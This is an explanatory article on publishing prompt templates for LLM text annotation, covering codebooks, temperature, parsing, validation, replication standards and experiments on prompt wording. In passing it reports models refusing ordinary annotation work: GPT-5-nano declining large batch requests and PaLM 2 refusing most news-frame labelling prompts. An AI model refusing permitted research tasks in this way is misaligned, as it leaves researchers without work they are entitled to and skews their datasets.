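# Publishing prompt templates for text annotation with language models: replication and the effect of prompt wording

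## How a language model labels text from a prompt template

Text annotation means giving each text in a collection a label or score according to stated rules. Social scientists use it to turn writing into data. A political scientist might label thousands of news reports by type of protest, or a communication researcher might label posts by whether they support a law, and then count the labels or run regressions on them. For decades, research assistants with some training did this by hand, or crowd workers did it more cheaply on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead used large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They write the rules in ordinary language, send them to the model with a text, and record the answer as that text's label.

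A prompt template consists of instructions, which normally stay the same from one text to the next, and a slot for each new text. It is usually short enough to print in an appendix. Changes in its wording can change the labels, so anyone checking a result based on those labels has good reason to ask for it.

### From codebook to filled-in prompt

The rules come from a codebook, which contains the written definitions and decision rules that human or machine annotators are to follow. Everyday words are too vague to replace these definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects data on demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A researcher who asks a model to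 label "protests" without defining the term may get labels that fit neither project.

A template puts the codebook, or a condensed version of it, in the prompt. Here is an invented example for a researcher who wants to know whether talk about content moderation (screening, flagging and removing what users post) grew after a platform changed its rules.

```
ROLE
You are a research assistant who labels social media posts.

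TASK
Decide whether the post below concerns content moderation.

CATEGORY DEFINITIONS
RELEVANT: the post discusses how platforms or governments control
what users may publish, including removals, warnings and bans.
NOT_RELEVANT: the post discusses anything else.

DECISION RULES
1. A post that carries a warning but does not discuss it is
   NOT_RELEVANT.
2. A complaint about one banned user or one deleted post is RELEVANT.

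EXAMPLES
"The site's new hate speech rules start on Monday." -> RELEVANT
"Those vaccine figures are made up." -> NOT_RELEVANT

OUTPUT FORMAT
Answer with one label and no other text.

POST
{post}
```

For each item, a short program copies the post into the slot and sends the filled-in prompt to the model. One example is the post "Third suspension this year for my brother, and all he did was share a news link." Its author never mentions moderation as a topic, so a reader with only the definitions might be unsure how to label it. Under decision rule 2 of the codebook, the post is RELEVANT.

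Researchers divide the same material in different ways. Halterman and Keith give each category a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what falls inside and outside it, and optional examples of both. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose a standard script that lists signals for and against each category and includes a yes-or-no question to separate any two categories that are easy to confuse. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, built a seven-part template for classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Their template also includes a description of the original paper and its data, and an instruction to reason step by step.

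Many prompts that researchers use are much less detailed than any of these. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 27 papers in leading journals that used LLMs to measure social concepts. In 13 of them, the researchers named a concept with a word or short phrase and did not define it. One prompt asked the model to answer 1 or 0 to whether a post was offensive, without defining "offensive".

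Prompts also differ in whether they contain worked examples. A zero-shot prompt has only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also includes some texts with their correct labels. The invented template is few-shot, but it has fewer examples than the five to ten per category that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera allow for. The examples can also change from text to text. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the labelled texts most similar to each new one and insert 8 to 20 of them, depending on the dataset. Such a template has two slots, one for the examples and one for the text to be labelled. To rebuild the prompts, an outsider also needs the pool of labelled texts and the search procedure.

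### How the model generates a label

A conventional text classifier computes one score for each category and returns the category with the highest score. An LLM has no such list of categories inside it. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), turns the scores into probabilities, and selects one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare this to a vastly enlarged logistic regression, with thousands of internally computed features in place of a few chosen predictors. If sᵢ is the score of token i, then

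P(next token is i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The scores depend on all the text so far: the role, the definitions, the examples, the post, and any part of the answer the model has already generated. The definition of RELEVANT can influence the label only by shifting these scores. The label's name, the examples, and the associations with "content moderation" that the model learned in training can shift them too. A correct label therefore does not prove that the researcher's definition produced it. Mishra and colleagues start their study from this point.

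Temperature controls how random the selection is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. Suppose that for the post about the suspended brother only two tokens matter, one that begins RELEVANT, with a score of 2, and one that begins NOT_RELEVANT, with a score of 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%, so about one run in four would give NOT_RELEVANT. At temperature 0.2 the gap between the divided scores is 5 instead of 1, and the model gives RELEVANT more than 99% of the time. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score.

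Fang and colleagues recommend low temperatures for labelling, and a fixed random seed where the software offers one, but outputs can still vary. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), a study of prompt design for social science texts, reports that identical requests to rate emotionality sometimes returned different outputs at temperature 0. Fang and colleagues mention the scheduling of requests on the provider's servers as one possible cause of such variation.

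### From output to label

A parser is the code that converts the model's text output into a category that the statistical software can use. When the output is the single word RELEVANT, this conversion takes almost no processing.

Halterman and Keith give a messier example from Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They gave it a news report from Pakistan about a schoolboys' demonstration that ended in scuffles and firing. The prompt listed twelve categories and ended with a reminder to write the label "with no other text". The model wrote the label for a violent political demonstration, then added an explanation and a note on why the event was not a riot, and stopped mid-sentence. Their parser compared the beginning of the output with the list of valid labels and discarded the rest.

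Parsers can also introduce errors. With the invented template, code that only searches the output for "RELEVANT" would also find it inside "NOT_RELEVANT" and mark every post as relevant. Many researchers now avoid free text by using structured output, which forces the answer into a specified format. Fang and colleagues, who scored how specific students' study goals were, required an integer from 0 to 2 and a separate field for the reasoning. Without that restriction, the model might write the score as "two" or put it in the middle of a sentence.

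Some outputs contain no valid label. In a stress test where Mishra and colleagues attached definitions to the wrong labels, Mistral-7B gave invalid answers for about 1% of protest reports, which had eight possible categories, and for almost 9% of sentences from party platforms, which had 49. Models also refuse some texts, or a provider's content filter blocks them. Desai and colleagues found one study that discarded such texts and another that repeated the request until the model returned a number. Neither approach is clearly safe. For example, if the blocked posts are mostly abusive, a dataset without them will understate abuse. Only 4 of the 27 papers reported how the researchers extracted labels from the output.

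### Comparison with gold labels

Researchers check the model's labels by comparing a sample of them with gold labels, the human labels used as the standard. In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Törnberg (2024) gives a practical minimum of 20 to 30 texts per category and says that more is generally better. Gold labels can also be wrong, and careful people disagree about hard texts, so a mismatch may not be the model's error.

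The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of texts on which the model's label matches the gold label. Törnberg warns that it is misleading when one category dominates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 gold-labelled posts concern content moderation. A program that always answers NOT_RELEVANT is 90% accurate but identifies none of them. A model that marks 120 posts as RELEVANT and is right about 80 of them is 94% accurate, only four percentage points higher, even though it identifies 80 of the 100 relevant posts.

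The F1 score separates the two. It combines precision, the share of the model's RELEVANT labels that are correct (80 of 120, or 0.67), with recall, the share of the truly relevant posts that the model found (80 of 100, or 0.80):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.73 for this model and 0 for the program that never outputs RELEVANT. With more than two categories, researchers compute F1 for each category and average the results, sometimes giving larger categories more weight.

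The comparison also helps researchers find faults in the prompt. Fang and colleagues checked an early version of their prompt on ten conversations. The model's score matched the expert's in three and was exactly one point too high in the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.22. One of the wrong scores came with reasoning that described the student's goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the researchers wanted to measure only specificity. After they revised the prompt, alpha reached 0.89.

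A prompt revised to fit a particular set of texts will look better on those texts than on new ones, so the gold labels used for revision can't also be used to validate it. Törnberg insists that validation come after the prompt is final, on texts that weren't used to write it.

Once the labels pass, the model labels the remaining posts, and the results become a column in a dataset. The researcher in the invented example would compare the share of RELEVANT posts before and after the platform's rule change, or enter the label in a regression. Errors in the labels carry over into this downstream analysis, which is the only part that matters to most readers. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, the true slope between two variables was 0.50. The estimated slope was 0.49 with error-free scores and 0.29 with random error added to the predictor.

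### How the practice spread

*Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, which tested a language model as an annotator, appeared in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), which later guides and critiques often discuss, followed in March. It used 6,183 tweets and news articles, and trained political science students had already labelled most of them for an earlier project on content moderation. The researchers gave the students' codebooks, with the same wording, to crowd workers and to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used zero-shot prompts and submitted each tweet in its own new session, after a line that began "Here's the tweet I picked, please label it as".

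The model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, measured against the students' labels. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, around a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. Two runs of the model gave the same label 91% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 0.2. Pairs of trained annotators agreed 79% of the time, and pairs of crowd workers agreed 56% of the time.

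These figures need some care. The accuracy calculation included only texts on which both trained annotators had agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. And a model that agrees with itself may simply repeat the same mistake. On new tweets from 2023 the model identified relevance correctly only 59% of the time. Gilardi and colleagues traced the problem to tweets about the suspension of particular users, a case for which the prompt had no examples. (Decision rule 2 in the invented template exists for exactly such posts.)

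Still, the low price and convenience attracted researchers. By 2024 Törnberg was calling the field "something of an academic Wild West", with no agreed standards for researchers or reviewers. *A New Literature Review of LLM Usage Patterns in Computational Communication Research* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a review that found 1,434 highly relevant articles using generative AI to analyse the content of texts. The number of articles rose sharply in 2023 and grew again in 2024. Adoption has been slower in the most selective journals. Desai and colleagues found only 27 papers to examine among 2,143 articles published in eight flagship social science journals between 2022 and late 2025, and 25 of the 27 used LLMs for annotation.

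## What a published template lets others check

Political science journals commonly ask authors to upload their data and code. For a study built on machine labels, the upload may hold only a finished column of labels and the script for the regression. A reader can run the script and get the published coefficient without learning whether the labels are trustworthy. Social Science Space's *International Debate* makes the same complaint about data collection in general, that rerunning an analysis "sets a far weaker standard than reproducibility of the data". Remaking hand-coded data means hiring and training new coders, but a reader who has the texts, the model and the prompt may be able to remake machine labels in an afternoon.

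### Rerunning, varying and reapplying a prompt

The word "reproducibility" covers several checks, and a study can pass one and fail another. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) set out the main distinctions for political science in *Replication for language models*, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera adopt these distinctions with some changes.

In an exact replication, someone runs the same code, prompt and model on the same data and should get the reported result. For the invented content moderation study, a second researcher would put the same posts through the same template and expect the same change in the share of RELEVANT posts. This quality control can expose a faulty parser, a missing batch of posts, or a template in the appendix that differs from the one the researcher used. It doesn't test whether the definition of RELEVANT was sensible.

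A finding is robust if the same data give a similar result under other reasonable prompts, models or model versions. To test this, the second researcher keeps the same posts but rewords the definition, or switches to another company's model, and checks whether the reported change still appears. Barrie and co-authors discuss robustness as part of replication, and ask how far a result depends on access to one system. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat robustness as a separate property.

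Researchers can also keep the model and change the data, as Gilardi and colleagues did when they applied their task to new tweets from 2023. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reserve the word "reproducibility" for this check. Other fields reverse this usage. The US National Academies, for example, use "reproducibility" for a rerun on the same data and "replicability" for a new study with its own data. Illmer, in *Works on My Machine* (2025), notes that usage differs even within fields, and quotes an earlier remark that "almost no one agrees upon what those terms mean". Readers are safest ignoring the label and checking what the researchers held fixed.

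Barrie and co-authors count crowd-sourced coding as robust, even though nobody can recruit the identical workers twice to replicate it exactly, because the combined labels of different crowds come close to expert judgement. On their account, proprietary language models are neither robust nor exactly replicable, since the provider may change or withdraw the model and outsiders can't regenerate the output exactly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this diagnosis but object to the comparison behind it, which set several models against a single pool of crowd workers. A single pool will naturally vary less, so a fair test would use several pools too, and nobody knows how stable the crowd workers' labels would then be.

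An exact replication has to use the template unchanged, including the output instructions and the examples, while a test of robustness to wording varies it. A comparison of models also needs a fixed template. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), which scored the environmental positions of parties in the 2024 EU elections with a panel of models, gave every model the same prompt and input so that any differences in the scores would come from the models.

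### Why a summary of the prompt may not be enough

The argument for publishing the template is that labels depend on the exact prompt, which other researchers cannot recover from a prose summary in the methods section. They can rerun, vary or criticise only what they can read, so a paper that only summarises its prompt leaves out something its results depend on. Some steps in this argument have much more evidence than others, even though it looks obvious as a whole.

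Of the things a published template lets others check, dependence on wording has the most evidence, though the effect is uneven. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks and found that common additions to a prompt helped some models, hurt others and made little difference on one of the tasks. A researcher could probably reword many prompts without harming the results, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones, and testing this requires the original text.

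Suppose the methods section of the invented study summarized the prompt by saying that a model "classified each post by whether it concerned content moderation". That summary would fit both the template with decision rule 2, under which a complaint about one banned user is RELEVANT, and a template with the opposite rule. The post about the suspended brother, and every post like it, could get a different label under each template. If the platform's new rules led to a wave of suspensions, the choice of decision rule could determine whether talk about moderation seems to have grown.

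Prompts also contain material that few people would think to summarise. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested how many tweets a model can label in one request. One of their models, GPT-5-nano, sometimes refused large requests as outside its intended use, so they added a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the task) to prevent this. They put the exact text in their replication package. Without it, someone rerunning the study might have met the refusals and not known why. A published codebook is no substitute for the prompt. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera observe that researchers rarely copy codebook instructions into the prompt word for word, and they want both documents public so that readers can see what changed.

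Evidence from ordinary statistical work, however, suggests that a competent reader can often do without the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild the analysis code of 48 social science papers from scratch and regenerate results that the researchers had hidden from them. The best agents were "quite successful", though these were favourable cases because people had already verified that all 48 papers were reproducible.

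In *The reliability of replications* (2025), 85 teams tried to regenerate the numbers in a study of immigration and policy preferences. A random group of teams received the study and its code, while the rest received only a description of the method and results. With the code, 95.7% of results had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the significance cutoff, compared with 89.3% without it. The gap was much wider for results that matched to the second decimal place, at 76.9% with the code and 48.1% without it.

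Summarizing a prompt probably loses more information than summarizing a regression. Statistical methods have standard names, so another analyst can learn nearly everything from "logistic regression with controls for age and year". Instructions in ordinary language have no such names, so a summary like "posts about content moderation" leaves every borderline case undecided. This is only an argument by analogy, but an inexpensive experiment could test it by giving some teams the template and others only the methods section, then comparing their labels.

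If a researcher releases the texts and labels but no prompt, an outsider can still hand-code a sample to count the errors, or write a new prompt to see whether the finding holds. But if the new result differs, it will be hard to tell whether the definition, the examples, the model or the parser caused the difference. McLaren and colleagues argue that readers who lack such details can't judge whether the reported performance would hold under equally defensible choices. Some criticism also depends on seeing the exact wording. A reader of the invented template might object that rule 2 inflates the count by treating a complaint about one deleted post as a discussion of content moderation, but someone who had read only the summary would have no reason to raise this objection.

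A published template is not sufficient for replication. In the experiment with 85 teams, nearly a quarter of the results did not match the original to the second decimal, even when the team had the code. *The reliability of replications* attributes such failures to mistakes and variations in procedure. Similarly, Illmer writes that shared code is necessary for a rerun but may stop working when the packages it relies on change.

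### Rebuilding missing instructions and reusing shared ones

McLaren and colleagues had the exact instructions used by the human coders for only one of their four test tasks, which came from a team member's project. They reconstructed the codebooks for the other three from the original papers' appendices and supplementary materials, including the original examples where they could find them. When a model does badly on a reconstructed task, the cause may be the model, or the reconstruction may lack something the original coders knew.

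Readers can also see how a rebuilt task differs from the original, but only if both procedures are documented. For a task on the tone of economic news, at least seven crowd workers had rated each passage on a scale from 1 to 9. The reference labels came from averaging those ratings, splitting the averages into negative and positive, and dropping passages that averaged exactly 5. McLaren and colleagues had the models choose directly between negative and positive. This simplification is reasonable, but it means the models and the crowd workers answered different questions.

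To replicate 14 political science studies, Nakamura and colleagues wrote codebooks from the descriptions in the published articles. GPT-5.5 drafted the parts specific to each study, and the researchers checked the drafts against the articles and revised them where necessary. They name codebook quality as a limitation and explain that few original codebooks are public. Their main findings held when they repeated the analysis on three papers with original, more detailed codebooks.

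Nakamura and colleagues wanted to compare people with models. The comparison was fair even if their rebuilt codebook departed from the original, because both groups received the same one. The rebuilt codebook would be less useful for checking whether the published labels of those 14 studies were right, because a disagreement with the old labels might only mean that it defined the concept differently.

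In 2022, Bach, Sanh and colleagues released *PromptSource*, an early public collection of more than 2,000 natural language processing prompts for about 170 datasets, with software for writing and sharing new ones. Contributors wrote each prompt as a template linked to the fields of a dataset, so anyone could regenerate the exact input. Most of the datasets were standard tests for language models, so a political scientist would seldom find a ready-made prompt for their own concept there, but could see what a usable published template looks like.

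In social science, later studies have reused material from Gilardi and colleagues' study of tweets about content moderation, whose replication data were deposited in a public archive. Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared a range of models on the same tasks in *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*. Pipal and colleagues then took 3,962 of the tweets, with their human labels, and drew two worked examples per category from the original codebook.

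Researchers normally send one text per request and ask for one label, so they send the full instructions every time. Labelling 100,000 texts on four variables then takes 400,000 requests, compared with 4,000 if each request contains 25 texts and asks for all four labels. Pipal and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 1,000 tweets on eight models. For six of the eight, accuracy at 100 tweets per request was within two percentage points of accuracy at one, while the token cost fell by more than 80%. At the largest batch sizes, two OpenAI models lost between 27 and 36 points, and the parser could not read many of their outputs.

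Asking for several labels at once also tended to reduce accuracy only slightly. With ten variables per request, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy with one. With 25 variables, seven of the models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. To test whether the longer prompt caused the drop, Pipal and colleagues wrote a control prompt with only four variables and added background text to make it equally long. Models did as well on it as on the short four-variable prompt, so the number of simultaneous tasks was the cause. The whole experiment produced 963,151 labels and cost about $152. The team might not have run it if they had first needed to collect tweets and pay trained coders.

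The results cover short English tweets on one subject, and each condition ran only once, with the tweets in a single shuffled order. Several models labelled the topic variable more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the neighbouring tweets showed how the categories were distributed. If so, a tweet's label depends partly on the other tweets in the request. Anyone who wants to rerun such a study needs the template, the batch size and the order of the texts.

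### Objections to publishing

Exact replication is impossible once the provider has withdrawn the model. Open-weight models reduce this risk, and *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) recorded the specific revision of each one it used so that others could download the same files. A template remains useful after its model has gone, because other researchers can still dispute its definitions and run it on a current model to test robustness. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, urge social scientists to focus on inference about real human behaviour. By that standard, a finding that only one discontinued model could produce has little value.

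Publishing a template also risks spreading a flawed prompt. Ten studies that share a template may share its mistakes, and their agreement will then look like confirmation. Anyone who borrowed Gilardi and colleagues' prompt for newer tweets would have inherited its trouble with posts about suspended users. Reused data carry weaknesses too. In the tweets that Pipal and colleagues reused, only 35 of the 783 with a stance label were in favour, too few to give a reliable score for that category. Published labels can also end up in the training data of later models, which would inflate those models' scores on the same test. Keeping templates and data secret would only make the flaws harder to find. The sensible protection is to validate a borrowed template on one's own texts.

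The objection about discarded prompts is harder to answer. A researcher might try a dozen templates, keep the one that gives a significant result and publish it in full, and the result would replicate. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried, which allows both honest error and selective reporting. They consider a complete record unrealistic, so they ask researchers to explain how they reached the final prompt, what they changed along the way and how the changes affected the output. They concede that this won't prevent prompt-hacking.

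McLaren and colleagues limited their own choice of prompt by freezing their definitions, response options and examples before running any model. Like Törnberg, they want researchers who do revise their prompts to test the final version on fresh texts. They also suggest giving the model the human coders' codebook unchanged, which leaves much less to adjust. Outsiders can check that a prompt was frozen only if the researcher deposited it, before labelling began, somewhere that records the date. A test on fresh texts protects only the accuracy figure, so a researcher could still choose, from several prompts with similar accuracy, the one that gives the most convenient regression result. If the template is published, critics can at least make small changes to it and see whether the finding disappears.

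Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make exceptions for confidentiality, security and the limits of informed consent, and otherwise want researchers to release everything that licences and ethics allow. In many projects the template itself isn't sensitive, because the slot for the text is empty. Worked examples are harder to publish, since they are often real posts, interviews or case notes. A researcher can invent examples from the outset, as in the content moderation template. Replacing real examples with invented ones just before publication is less satisfactory, because the public template is then not the one that produced the labels. In that case the researcher could run both versions and report how many labels differ. If the codebook is confidential, a restricted archive may be the only option, and most readers will have to rely on the few people with access.

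### When a rerun counts as a success

Even when everything is public, a rerun may not give identical labels. According to *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, open-weight models on local hardware should give the same output each time if the researcher always takes the highest-scoring token and fixes the computing environment and the batching. But the two OpenAI models in Pipal and colleagues' study run only at temperature 1, so some variation is unavoidable, and no study that uses such models can be replicated if replication means identical output.

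Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a probabilistic standard that treats each run as one draw from a distribution of possible results. The original researcher runs the same prompt on the same model several times and reports the average performance and the spread. A replication succeeds if its results fall within a set band, for instance within two standard deviations of the reported mean. The band must be fixed in advance, because otherwise a replicator could decide how much difference to tolerate after seeing the result.

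In their example, Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, labelled political advertisements in three runs with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The mean is 0.5132 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so two standard deviations either side of the mean gives a range of roughly 0.511 to 0.515. A new run that scored 0.512 would count as a successful replication, but a score of 0.53 would not, and would suggest that the prompt, the model or the code had changed.

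Three runs are too few to set such a narrow band with confidence. If the scores are normally distributed, a faithful fourth run would fall outside it more than one time in five. Keeping false alarms down to 5% would require a band from about 0.508 to 0.518. More runs would help, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera say the number should depend on how much uncertainty the researcher observes. But if the band is wide enough to accommodate a variable model, a small parser bug might go unnoticed, so identical output is still the better test where a researcher can get it.

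The F1 score alone is also a poor target. Take 1,000 posts, half from before the platform's rule change and half from after, with 50 truly relevant posts in each half. Two runs both find 80 of the 100 relevant posts and raise 20 false alarms in each half, so both have an F1 of 0.73. The first run misses 20 relevant posts from before the change, and the second misses 20 from after it. The share of posts labeled RELEVANT therefore rises from 10% to 14% in the first run and falls from 14% to 10% in the second, although the true share is 10% in both halves. The example is extreme, but it shows why Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want bands for disagreement on individual texts and downstream coefficients as well as for performance.

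A replication can pass the test even if the labels are poor. The Gemma scores hardly changed between runs, but an F1 of 0.51 is low, and reproducing it would only confirm that the model is consistently mediocre at the task. The band also doesn't show how the model would have scored with differently worded instructions, because all three runs used the same prompt.

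## How the content of a prompt changes the labels

Adding a definition to a prompt, supplying examples, renaming a category or asking for a score instead of a label changes the prompt's content as well as its wording, and usually changes the labels too. General advice on prompting is a poor guide to how much the labels will change, or even whether they will improve.

### Definitions, scores, explanations and length

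*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large experiment on how the content of a prompt changes the labels. It used models from 2023, so its numbers are out of date, but later studies still build on its design. The experiment varied four features of the prompt: whether it defined the categories or only named them, whether it asked for a label or for a numerical score for each category, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was full length or about half as long. Combining these choices in every possible way gives 16 prompts.

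The team used the prompts to label the toxicity of comments, the stance of one tweet towards another about a rumour, and the framing of headlines about gun violence. A fourth task, sentiment in film reviews, had only eight prompts because no definitions existed for it. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and Falcon-7B, a small open-weight model, produced 362,928 annotations in total.

Defining the nine news frames in the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy on them from 53% to 68%. This makes sense because, without definitions, a headline about a poll on gun control could reasonably go under "public opinion", "gun control" or "politics". Adding definitions raised accuracy on toxicity by less than four points and did not improve it on rumour stance.

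Among the PaLM 2 answers that contained a usable label, accuracy on news frames rose from 62% to 76%, almost as large a gain as ChatGPT's. But the share of answers with a usable label fell from 40% to less than 1%, mostly because the model refused the task, so accuracy alone was a poor basis for recommending the prompt.

Asking for scores instead of labels made ChatGPT less accurate on all four tasks. On news frames, its accuracy was 67% with labels and 53% with scores. Models often gave every category the same score, or gave scores that added up to more than 1. Scores are useful, though, because they let researchers choose how high a score must be before a text counts as toxic.

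Asking for an explanation had the strangest effect. It raised the share of film reviews that ChatGPT labeled neutral from 20% to 54%, and lowered its accuracy from 46% to 36%. Crowd workers had labeled about 18% of the same reviews neutral. The summary figure of "34% more" neutral content means percentage points of all reviews.

Atreja and colleagues could not say why this happened. Their prompts for toxicity cast some doubt on the idea that writing an explanation led the model to a cautious answer. The full version told the model to put its answer on the first line and the explanation on the second, and an explanation that comes after the label can't influence it. If the models kept to that order, the request for an explanation was enough to shift the labels. Falcon-7B marked 78% of comments as toxic without the request and 92% with it, compared with 17% in the human labels.

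Halving the length of the prompt lowered all three models' accuracy on toxicity and raised it on sentiment, although the team had checked that the short versions left nothing out. All these figures are averages over the other features, so they don't show, for instance, whether definitions still help when the model has to return scores.

The published version of the study, *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), adds GPT-4o. It still reports that asking for scores reduced accuracy for every model and that asking for an explanation could greatly change the mix of labels.

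### Personas, step-by-step reasoning and examples

Many guides recommend opening a prompt with a persona, a short description of the role the model should play. Törnberg gives a sample prompt that addresses the model as an expert annotator of social media. In theory, as *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) explains, naming a role activates the patterns associated with it in the training data, so "therapist" might bring up what therapists know about negative beliefs. Chain-of-thought prompting, another popular addition, asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and became known for its results on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles.

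McLaren and colleagues tested both, along with worked examples, on models of 20 to 72 billion parameters. In one task, the models rated how far speakers in meetings of EU finance ministers approved of a proposal. In another, they judged whether speeches in the European Parliament made the effects of climate change seem near or distant. The other two tasks covered the tone of American economic news and the topics of speeches in New Zealand's parliament.

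Adding examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05. It lowered the average F1 of the two models that did best without examples, GPT OSS by about 0.04 and Qwen 3 by about 0.03. On the climate task, examples raised DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.39 to 0.68.

Giving Llama 3.1 the persona of an expert political scientist with long experience of annotation lowered its F1 on the climate task from 0.57 to 0.23. Asking it to reason step by step raised its F1 on the same task from 0.57 to 0.64. On economic news, the request for step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47. DeepSeek R1 already reasons before it answers, and McLaren and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning led it to abandon correct first judgements.

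Personas and chain-of-thought prompts barely changed F1 on average across all the models. Statisticians call this average a main effect. When the effect depends on something else, such as the model or the task, they call that an interaction. If a persona adds 0.1 to one model's score and takes 0.1 from another's, the main effect is zero, but the persona still matters to anyone who uses either model. In this benchmark, the interactions were consistently larger than the main effects, so a recommendation based on the average would have been useless to most users.

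Some of the individual numbers are uncertain. McLaren and colleagues ran each condition once, mostly at fairly high temperatures, and they report no confidence intervals. The largest changes are in the climate task, where only about 110 of the 1,037 sentences mention climate impacts, and the near-or-distant question applies to roughly 45 of them. A handful of sentences could account for a gain of 0.07. A loss of 0.34 is much harder to attribute to chance, but a second run would have helped.

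### How much detail the model needs

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, suspect that much prompting advice is out of date, because it is based on early models and prompts of a sentence or two. They tested how much of a codebook's text a model needs, using three codebooks from experimental economics that were written for human coders. They ran the tests on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and on two open-weight Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters.

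One codebook is for deciding whether a player's chat message contains a promise. The other two are for rating the strategic thinking in a message on a scale called level-k. A level-0 player ignores how others will reason, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, a level-2 player responds to level-1 opponents, and so on. Few people outside game theory would understand the term "level 2", whereas "promise" is an everyday word.

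The shortest prompt gave one line on the categories. The full version ran to as much as 1,500 words, with detailed rules, a description of the experiment and, for level-k, the theory. These are GPT 5.4's rates of agreement with the human coders, in percent:

| Prompt | Promises | Level-k, voting game | Level-k, coordination games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Full codebook, no examples | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
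| Full codebook with examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

In the promise task, the choice of model accounted for nearly all of the variation the design could explain, and the detailed rules had almost no effect. In the level-k task, the rules added more than 30 points. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that promises are a "recognition-heavy" task, in which the model already has the concept, while level-k is "learning-heavy".

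That account explains the effect of the rules better than the effect of the examples. If GPT 5.4 already had the coders' concept of a promise, 21 worked examples should not have added 14 points. More likely, its concept differed slightly from theirs, and the examples showed which borderline cases the coders counted as promises in a way the written rules did not. The promise codebook also had far more examples per category than the other two, so the design can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the task.

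GPT 5.4's agreement with humans ranges from 82% to 88%. The paper gives this as its headline figure for all four models, but in its own results they range from 68% to 88%, and the smallest model scores lowest, on the coordination games. As in Gilardi and colleagues' study, the scores exclude texts on which the two human coders disagreed. There were probably many such texts for promises, since the coders' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48 before they settled their differences.

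Step-by-step reasoning did not make up for missing rules. With the one-line prompt, it raised GPT 5.4's agreement by 20 points on the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points on the voting game. With the full codebook, it changed agreement by about a point at most on every task. Adding only a persona to the full codebook made no significant difference for any model.

Extra material can make the labels less accurate, though. The two smaller models did best on the voting game with detailed rules and little or no background about the experiment. *Navigating the Prompt Space* found something similar with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which sorted the titles of bills in the US Congress into 21 policy topics. The researchers tested every combination of topic descriptions, short notes on tricky cases, and examples. The first addition brought most of the improvement, while later ones helped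 little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

One of those notes dealt with abortion. The codebook for the bills puts abortion under civil rights, but the models kept labeling it as health. Both labels are reasonable, and a model could not infer from a bill's title which convention the coders had adopted.

### When definitions compete with label names and examples

Mishra and colleagues shuffled the definitions among the labels in three political science codebooks to test whether models followed them. If the definition of a rally appeared under "march", for example, a model that followed the definitions would label a rally a march.

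Mistral-7B followed the shuffled definitions for 11% of American protest reports, and for 56% it gave the label that had been right before the shuffle. For sentences from party platforms, the figures were 3% and 30%. Most of its other answers matched neither version. Llama 3.3, which is ten times as large, followed the shuffled definitions for about a quarter of the protest reports and none of the platform sentences. Its samples were smaller, with 200 texts each.

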